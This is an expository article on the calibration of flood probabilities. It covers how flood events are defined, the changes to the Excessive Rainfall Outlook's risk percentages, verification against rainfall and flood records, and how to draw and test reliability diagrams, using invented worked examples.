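# Calibration of flood probabilities and their use in evacuation and infrastructure decisions

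## What a 70% flood probability claims

A flood probability is the chance of a particular flood, expressed as a number from 0% to 100%. Weather services, river authorities and technology companies publish these probabilities, and emergency managers, dam operators and households use them to decide whether to prepare. A probability is worth acting on only if it is consistently related to what happens afterwards. The relation most people have in mind is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a forecaster is calibrated, floods follow about 70% of their 70% forecasts. Meteorologists call this reliability.

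### The event behind the number

"A 70% chance of flooding" is incomplete unless it specifies the place, the period and the water level. UCAR's *Introduction to Verification of Hydrologic Forecasts*, a training module for US river forecasters, uses the example of a hypothetical river whose flood stage, the height at which flooding begins, is 22 metres. A single forecast gives a 70% chance of exceeding 22 metres, a 30% chance of exceeding 24 and a 10% chance of exceeding 26. All three are flood probabilities, so someone who hears "70%" and pictures the 26-metre flood overestimates its probability by a factor of seven, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

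Place and period matter just as much. Google's *How does the Urban Flash Flood Model Work?* describes the probability that a flash flood will occur in an urban area 20 km by 20 km within the next 24 hours. The European Flood Awareness System has two map layers for the same severity, a river flow that recurs about once in five years on average. According to ECMWF, the European weather centre that provides the system's computing, one layer covers the next 48 hours and the other covers days two to seven. The Excessive Rainfall Outlook, a daily US map, gives the probability of heavy rain near a point, not of water in a street. A 70% chance of a flood somewhere in a 20 km square can mean a much lower chance for any one street inside it. For example, if each of ten towns had an independent 10% chance of flooding, the chance of a flood in at least one of them would be 65%.

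People misunderstand which event a forecast refers to more often than they misunderstand the percentage. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) questioned 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students, about rain forecasts. A US rain probability refers to measurable rain at a given point. Only 39% of respondents knew this; 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the forecast area. But 90% chose the right meaning of an 80% chance. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities a similar question. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning, which is rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was rain for 30% of the time.

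Both surveys concern rain, and the Eugene sample represents no wider population. Still, a flood probability also leaves listeners to guess what it refers to, and they could also mistake it for the flood's severity. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the confusion to a missing reference class, the set of events to which the probability belongs. Calibration needs that set too, because nobody can compute a frequency without knowing what to count.

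### Where flood probabilities come from

Many river forecasts start from an ensemble, a set of model runs with varied inputs or physics. For example, the AI weather ensemble that ECMWF (2025) brought into operation in July 2025 consists of 51 forecasts with slight variations. A hydrological model can turn each weather run into a river flow, and the share of runs showing a flood is the raw probability. ECMWF's *Hydrological Products* defines this probability for the Global Flood Awareness System as the percentage of ensemble members in which the river exceeds a set level within 30 days. If the river exceeds that level in 35 of 50 members, the raw probability is 70%.

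That 70% is the share of model runs that produce a flood. It matches how often real rivers flood only if the runs vary enough to cover the possible errors in the model and its inputs, and often they don't. *A Geometry-Informed Neural Operator surrogate of LISFLOOD-FP for rapid pluvial-fluvial flood forecasting* (2026) uses a 50-member ensemble for Forlì, Italy, that varies the size and timing of the river flows and the rainfall. The typical spread among members was 0.72 times the error in their average, whereas the ratio would be 1 in a consistent ensemble. Members that are too similar agree too often, which pushes the flood probability towards 0% or 100%. Only 8% of the points on the Forlì map had a flood probability between 5% and 95%, and some of that apparent confidence may come from the narrow spread. With only 20 members, as in *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising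 diffusion probabilistic model* (2026), the raw share can change only in steps of five percentage points.

Statistical and machine-learning models instead learn from past floods which conditions preceded them. Google's urban model is one example, described in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026). Flash floods often happen far from any river gauge, so the team used the language model Gemini to extract the places and times of past floods from news reports. They then trained a neural network on that list, together with weather data and local features such as topography and soil absorption. In this model, "flood" therefore means roughly a flood that was reported in the news.

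A classifier's output between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a frequency. *HaorFloodAlert* (2026), a 72-hour warning system for the wetlands of north-eastern Bangladesh, averages the outputs of two tree-based classifiers to get a base score. In live use, it adds 0.10 to 0.15 when upstream flow is high and 0.05 to 0.15 when a straight trend line fits 14 days of data closely enough, up to a combined limit of 0.30. A base score of 0.50, which the system classes as medium risk, can therefore become 0.80, which it classes as severe. The additions are a reasonable way to make alerts more sensitive, but the published test results cover only the base score, so they give no grounds for reading a live 0.80 as eight floods in ten such forecasts. Some machine-learning flood models produce no probability. In *AIFL*, Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) present a global model that predicts river flow, and they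 list probabilistic outputs among their future plans.

The remaining kind of flood probability is a chance per year, estimated from flood records without a weather forecast. Hydrologists take the highest flow of each year at a river gauge, fit a statistical curve to those peaks and use it to estimate how often the river will exceed a given flow. *Floods*, a US Geological Survey guide, gives ten years of data as the minimum and advises more confidence in estimates based on thirty.

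### Calibration as an equation

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, write perfect calibration as

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

In the calibration equation E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), X is the information the forecaster has, such as rainfall, soil moisture and river levels. The rule f turns that information into a probability, f(X), which is the number the public sees. Y is 1 if the flood happens and 0 if it does not. E means the average and the vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the average of Y over all the occasions on which the forecaster stated a particular probability. Because Y is always 1 or 0, this average is the share of those occasions on which a flood happened. The equation therefore requires a flood on 70% of the occasions when the forecast was 70%, and the same match at every other probability the forecaster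 uses.

The following example is invented. A forecaster issues one flood forecast a day for 1,000 days, and 41 floods follow.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Floods that followed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 41 | 4.1% |

The bottom row gives the base rate, also called climatology, which is the long-run frequency of floods regardless of the forecast. Here it is 4.1%. The low forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly, but the high ones show overforecasting, meaning that the stated probabilities are higher than the observed frequencies. Twenty forecasts of 70% should have been followed by about 14 floods, but only nine occurred.

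Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses a looser definition: a set of predictions is calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The invented forecasts add up to 49 floods, but only 41 occurred, so they fail this test too. Forecasts can pass it by luck, however, if those that are too high in one group offset those that are too low in another. The equation above rules this out because it applies to each stated probability separately. On either definition, as Höltgen points out, calibration concerns how many events occur, not which ones.

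### What one flood can prove, and what a hundred can

A calibrated forecaster should see 30% of their 70% forecasts followed by a day without a flood, so one such day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, though local reporters may say it was. A flood doesn't prove the forecast right either, since a forecaster who should have said 45% would also see plenty of floods.

A single outcome is only weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. Suppose floods follow one forecaster's 70% forecasts 70% of the time and another's 45% of the time, as in the invented table. After a 70% forecast, a dry day has a probability of 30% for the first forecaster and 55% for the second, so it favours the second by about 1.8 to 1. A flood favours the first by about 1.6 to 1. One day's outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

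These small ratios multiply over repeated forecasts. If 100 forecasts of 70% are calibrated and their outcomes are independent, the number of floods will fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time. A count of 66 is therefore consistent with calibration, but calibrated forecasts would produce 45 or fewer floods less than once in a million tries. For the 20 invented forecasts of 70%, calibrated forecasts would produce nine or fewer floods a little under 2% of the time, so a count that low is suspicious but not conclusive.

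Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance of flooding 100 times need not see exactly 70 floods. In the Eugene survey, 21% of respondents thought that a 20% chance meant rain on exactly two of ten similar occasions. Murphy and colleagues marked this answer wrong because probability and frequency have to agree only as the number of occasions grows without limit. Forecasts also provide a weaker test of calibration when they are not independent. One hundred forecasts for neighbouring villages during a single storm are closer to one test than to a hundred.

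### Calibrated and useless

Now replace the invented forecaster with one who states 4.1% every day. There is only one group of forecasts to check, all 1,000 of them, and 41 floods followed. The match is exact. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, which the original was not, and cannot tell one day from another. (A real forecaster would have to estimate the 4.1% from earlier years and would probably miss it slightly.)

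Rossellini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the forecaster's information X completely determines the outcome. The event happens exactly when X equals 1, which is 75% of the time. A forecaster who ignores X and always states 75% still satisfies the equation, so calibration alone does not penalize ignoring information.

The constant forecaster lacks sharpness and resolution. Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that sharpness is a property of the forecasts only, whereas calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes. Forecasters can therefore measure sharpness before they know whether a flood will occur. Resolution is how much observed frequencies differ between forecasts of different probability, so measuring it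 requires outcomes.

Sharpness and resolution are easy to confuse because good forecasters have both. If the 1,000 invented forecasts are randomly reassigned among the days, there are still 20 forecasts of 70% and five of 90%, so sharpness is unchanged. But floods now follow the forecasts in every group close to 4.1% of the time, so resolution almost disappears. A forecaster who states 10% before every flood and 90% before every dry day has perfect resolution but terrible calibration, and anyone who noticed the pattern could fix the forecasts by swapping the two numbers.

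The original invented forecaster's probabilities have resolution. Floods followed 12 of the 25 forecasts of 70% or 90%, a frequency of 48%, which is nearly twelve times the base rate of 4.1%. An emergency manager would get far more from these overconfident forecasts than from a constant forecast of 4.1%. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* similarly says that seasonal forecasts that stay near the base rate offer planners little beyond the historical record. Gneiting and colleagues' rule for this trade-off is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

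### A day, a year and the damage

A flood's annual probability can differ greatly from the probability that it will happen tomorrow. The "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any one year, which is called its annual exceedance probability. USGS notes that this chance is the same at the start of every year. It averages about 0.003% a day, but when a storm stalls upstream, the forecast for tomorrow might still be 70%. The two figures are consistent because the annual probability averages over all weather, while the forecast depends on the weather now approaching.

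Some flood products combine a severity level with a forecast probability. A purple point on the Global Flood Awareness System's map marks a river with at least a 20% chance of exceeding its 20-year level during the next 30 days. The 20-year level defines the severity, and the 20% is the forecast. If floods were spread evenly over the seasons, the chance in any 30-day period would be about 0.4%, so even a 20% forecast is nearly fifty times the usual risk.

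Neither kind of probability measures harm. In UCAR's example, someone responsible for facilities that are very sensitive to flood stage starts preparing for an evacuation when the probability reaches 20%, while someone running a business that is much less sensitive to flooding does nothing until 80%. At 70%, only the first is preparing, but neither has misunderstood the forecast. A less likely flood may also deserve more attention if it would be more severe. On UCAR's hypothetical river, the 10% chance of passing 26 metres may matter more than the 70% chance of passing 22 metres, depending on what people have built between those heights.

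## Defining the flood event and choosing the record to check against

Testing a flood probability requires deciding what counts as the event and which record will show whether it happened. The Excessive Rainfall Outlook is a good example because the US National Weather Service has changed both the outlook's definition of the event and its percentages over the years, and has published the reasons. Forecasters at the service's Weather Prediction Center draw the outlook as a map of the contiguous United States with four risk categories: Marginal, Slight, Moderate and High. High means a probability of at least 70%.

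### What has a 70% chance

The Weather Prediction Center's *Excessive Rainfall Forecast* (2026) defines the event as rainfall that exceeds flash flood guidance within 40 km (25 miles) of a point. Flash flood guidance is the amount of rain in a given period that hydrologists expect to make small streams flood. Regional River Forecast Centers issue it for periods of one, three and six hours. Rainfall that exceeds any one of these values counts as an event, according to the Center's *About the Excessive Rainfall Forecast*.

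This threshold changes over time, unlike a river's flood stage. Wet ground absorbs less water, so the guidance falls after a storm. The Weather Prediction Center's *Excessive Rainfall Discussion* (2026) for 26 October reported that models showed a roughly 30% chance of rain falling faster than an inch an hour in the southern Plains. The forecasters thought such rates would probably not exceed the hourly guidance across most of the area, but could do so where recent rain had saturated the soil. The same inch of rain can count as an event in one county and not in the next. For the second and third days ahead, forecasters have had to use the first day's guidance, even though rain in the meantime will change it.

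The event also depends on the period the forecast covers. A Day 1 outlook normally covers 24 hours, ending at 12:00 Universal Time, which is early morning in the United States. The October discussion included an update that covered only the 20 hours from 16:00 to 12:00 the next day, so the morning map and the update apply to slightly different events.

A circle with a radius of 40 km covers about 5,000 square kilometres, more than twelve times the area of the squares in Google's urban flood model. If rain exceeds guidance anywhere in that circle, the event has happened for the point at its centre. A particular house is several steps away from this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outlook gives a 70% chance. If guidance is exceeded somewhere in the circle, there is a 10% chance that this happens in the small basin draining past the house. Half of such exceedances push the stream out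 of its banks, and one in five of those floods reaches the house. The chance of the house flooding in this way is 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 0.7%, a hundredth of the number on the map. (The house could also flood from a blocked drain, or from a river that rises because of rain far upstream.)

The Weather Prediction Center says the outlook is not intended as a specific forecast of flash flooding, but news coverage can drop this distinction. KSL's *Rare high flood risk for potentially 'catastrophic' impacts* described back-to-back High days in southern Texas as a high risk of flooding rain. This was reasonable shorthand for a storm that led to dozens of water rescues, but nobody could test a percentage against that phrase.

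### From one basin to a whole area

If 20 small basins each have a 6% chance of flooding tomorrow, and they flood independently, the chance that all 20 stay dry is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. The chance that at least one floods is therefore 71%.

Floods in real basins are rarely independent, because one storm can soak many basins. Correlation leaves each basin's 6% chance unchanged but usually lowers the chance that at least one basin in the area floods, as these invented cases show.

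| How the 20 basins flood | Chance that at least one floods | Average number flooded when any do |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 6% each | 71% | 1.7 |
| 12% each on half of days, 0% on the rest | 46% | 2.6 |
| 60% each on one day in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 12 |
| All together or not at all | 6% | 20 |

In every row, the average is 1.2 flooded basins a day. Positive correlation means floods happen on fewer days, with more basins flooding on each, which matters to a county with only a few rescue boats. If storms are so small that a flood in one basin makes a flood next door less likely, the chance that at least one basin in the area floods rises above 71%.

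The flood probability for an area doesn't determine the probability for each basin in it, which also depends on how often the basins flood together. If the chance of a flood somewhere among 20 similar basins is 70%, the chance for each one could be as low as 3.5%, if only one floods at a time, or as high as 70%, if they all flood together. If they flood independently, it is just under 6%. A household that wants its own probability needs a forecast for its own basin, or at least a record of how often that basin floods when there is a flood somewhere in the area.

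### How High went from 15% to 70%

High has carried three different percentages since 2006, and the largest jump came mostly from a change in the area.

| Category | From 2006, at a point | From October 2017, within 25 miles | From February 2022, within 25 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2–5% (added in 2016) | 5–10% | At least 5% |
| Slight | 5–10% | 10–20% | At least 15% |
| Moderate | 10–15% | 20–50% | At least 40% |
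| High | Over 15% | Over 50% | At least 70% |

The National Weather Service, in *Changes to the WPC Excessive Rainfall Outlook* (2017), said the first change would align the definition with existing practice. Two years of verification had shown that the outlook was already better calibrated for rain within 25 miles of a point than for rain at the point itself. The service also thought a High risk of more than 50% would be more intuitive than one of more than 15%, and it wanted to match its Storm Prediction Center's outlooks for tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. A further, technical reason was that the probability at a "point" depends on the size of the grid squares in which forecasters measure the rain.

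The basin calculation provides a check on the conversion. If places flooded independently, it would take about four of them to turn a 15% chance at one place into a 50% chance for an area, and about two to turn 5% into 10%. A circle of 5,000 square kilometres contains many more small basins than that, so the new percentages are consistent with neighbouring basins tending to flood together. The check is only rough, because the service chose round numbers and had doubts about the calibration of the old percentages.

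In 2022 the National Weather Service changed the probabilities assigned to the risk categories in its Excessive Rainfall Outlook but kept the same event definition and forecasting approach. In *Updating Excessive Rainfall Outlook Probability Definitions* (2022), the service reported that about 25% of the area under Slight risk had been within 25 miles of rain exceeding guidance, although the category was labeled 10–20%. It attributed this to better weather models, which let forecasters draw risk areas more precisely, so the event occurred across a larger share of each area. Forecasters could have restored calibration by drawing larger areas to bring the frequency back below 20%, but this would have added places where they did not expect the event and made the map less useful.

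The service described this as no change for users. That is true for an emergency manager who acts on the word "High" or the colour of the map, but not for one whose plan takes effect at a probability of 60%. A High area did not clearly meet that threshold before February 2022 but did afterwards, even though the same forecasters were drawing the same sort of area for the same sort of storm. Anyone testing archived outlooks also has to know which definition applied on each date.

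In August 2026, the National Weather Service proposed a third revision, which would add a fifth category called Enhanced (*Soliciting Comments on the Proposed Changes to the Excessive Rainfall Outlook*, 2026). Enhanced would start at 25%, between Slight at 15% and Moderate at 40%, and High would stay at 70%. The new category would let forecasters signal a raised risk without the stronger messaging that goes with Moderate. The service took comments until 5 September and gave no date for a decision.

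The change had apparently not taken effect by mid-November. Carter (2026), in *NOAA's Weather Prediction Center warns of level 3 Florida Weather Flooding threat*, reported on 18 November that parts of Florida's Atlantic coast were at level 3 out of 4. Level 3 is Moderate (at least 40%) on the current scale but would be Enhanced (at least 25%) on the proposed one. The Storm Prediction Center already uses five levels, so "level 3" currently means different things for floods and for tornadoes. The proposal would remove that mismatch, but anyone reading the archive would have to keep track of another date on which the scale changed.

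### Five years of outlooks against the rain

*Verifying and Redefining the Weather Prediction Center's Excessive Rainfall Outlook Forecast Product* (Erickson, Albright and Nelson, 2021) is the main published test of the outlook. It compares every outlook from January 2015 to December 2019 with a national rainfall analysis that combines radar estimates and rain gauges. It counts a point as having had the event if the analysed rain exceeded flash flood guidance anywhere within 40 km. It applies the 2017 definition to all five years, including the years before that definition existed.

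Their measure of reliability is fractional coverage, the share of a forecast area that those circles cover. If forecasters draw a Moderate area of 50,000 square kilometres and the circles cover 15,000 of them, the coverage is 30%, which falls inside the 20–50% range that defined Moderate at the time. Coverage is an observed frequency like those in the table of 1,000 invented forecasts, except that it counts places instead of days. Each point in the area has its own forecast of rain exceeding guidance nearby, and the coverage is the share of points where this happened. But the points are not independent tests, because the same storm affects all of them.

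Erickson and colleagues averaged the coverage over all the areas in each category. The averages for Slight, Moderate and High all fell within their defined ranges, so the outlook was reliable by this test. The results hardly differed between forecasts for the first, second and third days.

The test is fairly easy to pass, though. The Moderate range was 30 percentage points wide, and any High average above 50% would have passed. High areas were also rare, appearing on 4.36% of days between 2015 and 2018, or about 64 days. Averaging over areas can also misrepresent how often the event occurred. If each area counts equally, a small one with 100% coverage and one nine times larger with 20% coverage average 60%, although the event occurred at only 28% of the points in the two areas combined. Regional errors can also offset each other. An internal study at the centre found that forecasters used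 Slight too often in Arizona's mountains and too seldom in the lower terrain.

The Weather Service chose the 2017 percentage ranges after looking at results from two of the five years that Erickson and colleagues tested, so some agreement was to be expected. When they restricted the test to August 2016 through the end of 2019, coverage was just above the defined range for Slight on all three days and for Moderate on the first day. The service corrected this drift in 2022.

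### When the record misses a flood

Rain that exceeds guidance is a proxy for flooding. Some streams stay within their banks when rain passes the threshold, and others flood below it. Nobody has a complete list of actual floods to use instead.

The Weather Service collects local storm reports from people who see flooding, so a flood in an empty canyon at night may go unreported. River gauges are more objective, but many streams don't have one. Erickson and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the centre's Unified Flooding Verification System, which combines storm reports and US Geological Survey gauge observations with two proxies: rain exceeding flash flood guidance, and rain exceeding the amount expected about once in five years at that location.

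Against this combined record, coverage rose to the top of the defined ranges or slightly above them. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because an event in any source counts, so adding a source cannot lower the frequency. Some of the added events are floods that the guidance missed, and others are heavy rain that caused no flooding. Erickson and colleagues concluded that the categories would need higher percentages if the centre redefined the outlook around the combined record. Otherwise, forecasters should draw larger areas or issue the categories more often. The probabilities on a map can therefore be well calibrated for one definition of the event but too low for another.

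The choice of record can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low, as it did for one day in August 2018. Forecasters had drawn two Slight areas, one in the Northeast and one over the High Plains. Erickson and colleagues turned each record into the probability map that a forecaster might have drawn with perfect knowledge of what happened. Storm reports and gauges supported only the north-eastern area, so the High Plains forecast looked like a false alarm. But the rainfall proxies indicated several likely floods there, in thinly populated parts of Colorado and New Mexico. With all the sources pooled, the map had four Moderate areas and a High one, so the original forecast looked far too low.

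Population density also affects which forecasts appear to succeed. Erickson and colleagues found that when the Gulf Coast and the mid-Atlantic states face an equal threat, the mid-Atlantic forecast is more likely to verify. They attribute this to the region's denser population, which produces more storm reports and gauge observations. A forecaster who learned from that record would gradually assign higher probabilities to more populated areas, even if the flooding were the same.

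Missed reports can reverse the verdict on a forecaster. In the invented example of 1,000 forecasts and 41 floods, nine floods followed the 20 forecasts of 70%, which looked like overforecasting. If observers had recorded only two of every three floods, the true count would be 13 or 14, a frequency of about 68%, and the 70% forecasts would be well calibrated. So would the 90% forecasts. But about 27 floods, instead of 18, would have followed the 900 forecasts of 2%. That is a frequency of 3%, so these forecasts, which matched the record exactly, would be too low. It is therefore worth estimating how many floods a record leaves out before using it to correct a forecaster.

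### Training a model on a different event

For a machine-learning forecast, the record must be chosen before training, because the model learns its probabilities from that record. Colorado State University's Machine Learning Probabilities system produces first-guess maps for the outlook's forecasters. It uses random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. *Use of a Machine Learning Algorithm in the Prediction of Extreme Rainfall* (Klein, 2020) describes a version that predicts whether 24-hour rainfall within 40 km of a point will exceed the amount expected about once in one or two years. The definition of this event does not use flash flood guidance.

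Hill, Schumacher and Green (2024), in *Observation Definitions and Their Implications in Machine Learning–Based Predictions of Excessive Rainfall*, tested how changing the definition of the event affects forecasts. They trained one version of a machine learning model on rare rainfall amounts together with flash flood reports, and another on the Unified Flooding Verification System. They found that regional differences in how often each record contains an event helped determine where and when each version issued forecasts, and therefore how skilful and reliable those forecasts were.

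A once-a-year rainfall happens about equally often everywhere by definition, whereas events in the combined record cluster in particular regions. Models trained on the two records therefore learn different base rates for the same place. The difference can appear in forecasts for a single storm. Green, Hill and Schumacher found in *Understanding Training Data Components for Excessive Rainfall Machine-Learning Models* that two versions of the system issued different maximum probabilities for the heavy rain that reached California on 14 March 2023.

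Models trained on the combined record also seemed to need less data, as they could match models trained on a longer period of the rare-rainfall record. In the data that Hill and colleagues (2024) published, the main training sets cover 1,242 days for the combined record and 3,896 days for the rare-rainfall record. They take this as a sign that the combined record represents excessive rainfall and its effects better. That may well be right, but their data also use the combined record to check the forecasts from October 2020 to October 2023, which favours a model trained on the same kind of event. The result is therefore good evidence about which training data to use when forecasts are judged against the combined record, but weaker evidence that streets flood about 70% of the time when either model gives a 70% probability.

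Hill and Schumacher (2024) report in *Medium-Range Excessive Rainfall Prediction with Machine Learning* that the system's forecasts beat a forecast based on the event's long-run frequency out to seven days ahead, and routinely beat human forecasts made more than a day ahead. In December 2026 the meteorologist Alan Gerard was still showing the system's forecasts to readers beside the official outlooks. In *A weekend of severe weather*, Gerard (2026) labels them AI flash flood probabilities, a natural name that leaves out the record used to define a flash flood when the model was trained.

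### What a stated probability must specify

The outlook's definition is unusually complete, but it doesn't account for severity. Rain that exceeds guidance by 1 millimetre counts the same as rain that exceeds it by 100. The National Weather Service's *Upcoming Changes to Storm Prediction Center* (2026) announced that the center would address a similar gap by issuing separate forecasts, starting in March 2026, of how intense severe weather would be if it occurred.

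Anyone who issues, buys or tests a flood probability should be able to fill in every row of this checklist before counting any outcomes.

| Item | Question | Answer for a High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | What has to exceed what? | Rain over one, three or six hours has to exceed flash flood guidance |
| Place | At one point or anywhere in an area, and how large an area? | Anywhere within 25 miles of a point |
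| Period | When does the forecast period start and end? | For Day 1, usually 24 hours ending at 12:00 Universal Time |
| Lead time | How far ahead did the forecaster issue it? | Varies, so test each forecast day separately |
| Severity | Does a worse event count for more? | No |
| Probability | Is it one number or a range? | A range, from 70% to 100% |
| Version | Which definition applied on that date? | At least 70% since February 2022; over 50% from October 2017 |
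| Record | What shows that the event happened, and what does it miss? | Radar and gauge rainfall compared with guidance; it misses floods from rain below guidance |

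## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots how often floods happened against the probability a forecaster gave them. Forecast probability is on the horizontal axis and observed frequency is on the vertical axis, both from 0% to 100%, so calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Drawing the diagram takes little more than counting, but it is harder to judge whether a point is far enough from the diagonal to matter, because floods are rare and several forecasts often concern the same storm.

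### From forecasts to points

The forecasts should come from a period or set of storms that nobody used to build the model. Developers adjust a model until it fits the floods in its training data, so a diagram drawn from those floods will usually make the model look more reliable than it will be in future. For example, Hess (2025), in *Radar Maxima*, fitted a heavy-rain forecast for the German weather service to data from December 2010 to the end of 2023 and tested it on 2024.

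The collection also has to include the days without floods. If someone checked the 1,000 invented forecasts against only the 41 flood days, floods would follow 100% of the forecasts in every group, and even the 90% forecasts would look too low. People who work with severe weather can easily make this mistake. Forecasters who tested Radar Maxima complained that it sometimes lowered probabilities too much, which Hess attributes to their focus on extreme events and their sensitivity to missed alarms. In some cases, the uncalibrated product they preferred had given a 100% chance of heavy rain that never fell.

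CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, warns in its guide to forecast verification that pooling different kinds of forecasts can hide differences in performance and bias the results towards the most common conditions. One-day and seven-day forecasts therefore belong on separate diagrams, as do forecasts for mountain streams and lowland rivers, as long as each diagram still has enough forecasts to be trustworthy.

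The next step is to divide the probabilities into bins, which are ranges such as 0–5%, 5–15% and 15–25%. The flood frequency in each bin is the number of floods divided by the number of forecasts. The diagram plots that frequency against the bin's average forecast, not its midpoint.

Plotting a bin at its midpoint is misleading because forecasts rarely spread evenly across the bin. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, an online plotting tool from the US weather agency, uses bins ten percentage points wide with midpoints of 5%, 15% and so on. In such bins, the 900 invented forecasts of 2% would appear at 5%. If a forecast on the boundary counts in the higher bin, the 10% forecasts would appear at 15% and the 70% forecasts at 75%. All five points would then lie below the diagonal, although 950 of the 1,000 forecasts match the observed frequencies exactly. If boundary forecasts count in the lower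 bin instead, the 2% and 10% forecasts share a bin. Their average is 2.4%, which matches the observed frequency of 23 floods in 950 forecasts. Plotting each bin at its average forecast gives the right answer under either boundary rule. The choice between midpoint and average matters most for rare events such as floods, because most of the forecasts are near the bottom of the lowest bin.

Finally, the diagram should show how many forecasts each bin contains, as a number beside each point or as a small histogram under the graph. The histogram also shows how sharp the forecasts are. For the invented forecasts, an ordinary histogram would be unreadable at the high end, because the bar for the five 90% forecasts would be 1/180 as tall as the bar for 2%. A logarithmic scale or printed numbers would solve this.

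### What the shape of the curve means

The invented forecasts give five points. The first two, at 2% and 10%, are on the diagonal. The third is slightly below it, because floods followed 24% of the 30% forecasts. Floods followed 45% of the 70% forecasts, a gap of 25 percentage points, and 60% of the 90% forecasts, a gap of 30. A line through the points rises throughout, but from the third point on it is increasingly far below the diagonal.

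A curve below the diagonal means the stated probabilities were too high (overforecasting), and a curve above it means they were too low. The slope shows resolution, so a horizontal line at the base rate would mean that floods were equally common whatever probability the forecaster gave. The invented curve falls below the diagonal on the right but still climbs from 2% to 60%, so the forecaster can tell dangerous days from safe ones and mostly errs by giving the dangerous ones probabilities that are too high.

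Many real curves are flatter than the diagonal and cross it. This usually indicates overconfidence, with low forecasts too low and high forecasts too high. The Met Office gives the example of a seasonal temperature forecast for an event with a base rate of 20%, where the event happens about 55% of the time when the forecast is 65%. A curve steeper than the diagonal means the forecaster was too cautious and could have given probabilities further from the base rate.

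Some diagrams include a "no-skill" line halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the base rate. For a forecast above the base rate, a point above the no-skill line means that the observed frequency was closer to the forecast than to the base rate, so the forecast had a lower mean squared error than the base rate would have had. For the invented 70% forecasts, the no-skill line is at 37% and the observed frequency was 45%. Those forecasts were 25 percentage points too high, but the base rate of 4.1% would have been about 41 points too low.

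### Testing the gap at 70%

A point can miss the diagonal by chance. This is unlikely for the 70% forecasts, because nine or fewer floods would follow 20 calibrated and independent forecasts only about 1.7% of the time. The 90% forecasts have a larger gap but provide weaker evidence, because there are only five of them. If they were calibrated, three or fewer floods would follow about 8% of the time. For the 30% forecasts, six or fewer floods out of 25 would happen 34% of the time, so that gap alone isn't evidence of miscalibration.

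In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) proposed adding consistency bars to the graph to show how far each observed frequency could stray if the forecasts were calibrated. A computer treats the stated probabilities as correct and simulates an outcome for each forecast, so a 70% forecast produces a flood in about 70% of simulations. It counts the floods in each bin, repeats the process many times, and marks the range that contains, say, 95% of the bin's simulated frequencies. For the invented forecasts, the binomial distribution gives these ranges directly.

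| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Observed frequency | 95% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 2% | 1.1–3.0% |
| 10% | 50 | 10% | 2–18% |
| 30% | 25 | 24% | 12–48% |
| 70% | 20 | 45% | 50–90% |
| 90% | 5 | 60% | 60–100% |

Only the 70% point falls outside its bar. With five bars, at least one point would fall outside a little over 10% of the time even if every forecast were calibrated. One point just outside its bar is therefore weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks.

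Bins often contain forecasts of several different probabilities. Verkade (2023), in *Confidence intervals for the reliability diagram*, calculates the expected deviations for this case with the Poisson binomial distribution, which gives the number of events when each has its own probability. Merging the invented 70% and 90% forecasts gives a bin of 25 forecasts with an average probability of 74%, and 12 of them were followed by floods. If the forecasts were calibrated, 12 or fewer floods would occur about 0.4% of the time. The merged bin is stronger evidence of overforecasting than either group alone, but an analyst who merged the bins only after seeing both points fall below the diagonal should discount that evidence somewhat.

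A forecaster needs roughly 320 independent 70% forecasts to estimate how often floods follow them to within about five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The invented forecaster issues 20 such forecasts in 1,000 days, so collecting 320 would take about 44 years. Researchers shorten the wait by pooling forecasts from many rivers, stations or map squares, though few of the pooled forecasts are independent.

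### Forecasts that share a storm

Suppose the 20 invented forecasts of 70% came from four slow-moving storms, each of which kept the forecast at 70% for five days. Two-thirds of such storms settle over the river as expected, and each day then has a 95% chance of a flood. The other third pass to one side, and each day has only a 20% chance. The average chance over all storms is exactly 70%, so the forecasts are calibrated. But the chance of nine or fewer floods would be about 12% instead of 1.7%, and the consistency bar would stretch from 30% to 100%, which includes the observed 45%.

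A common rule of thumb for the equivalent number of independent forecasts is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of forecasts per storm and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Here m is 5 and ρ is about 0.6, so the 20 forecasts carry about as much information as six independent ones.

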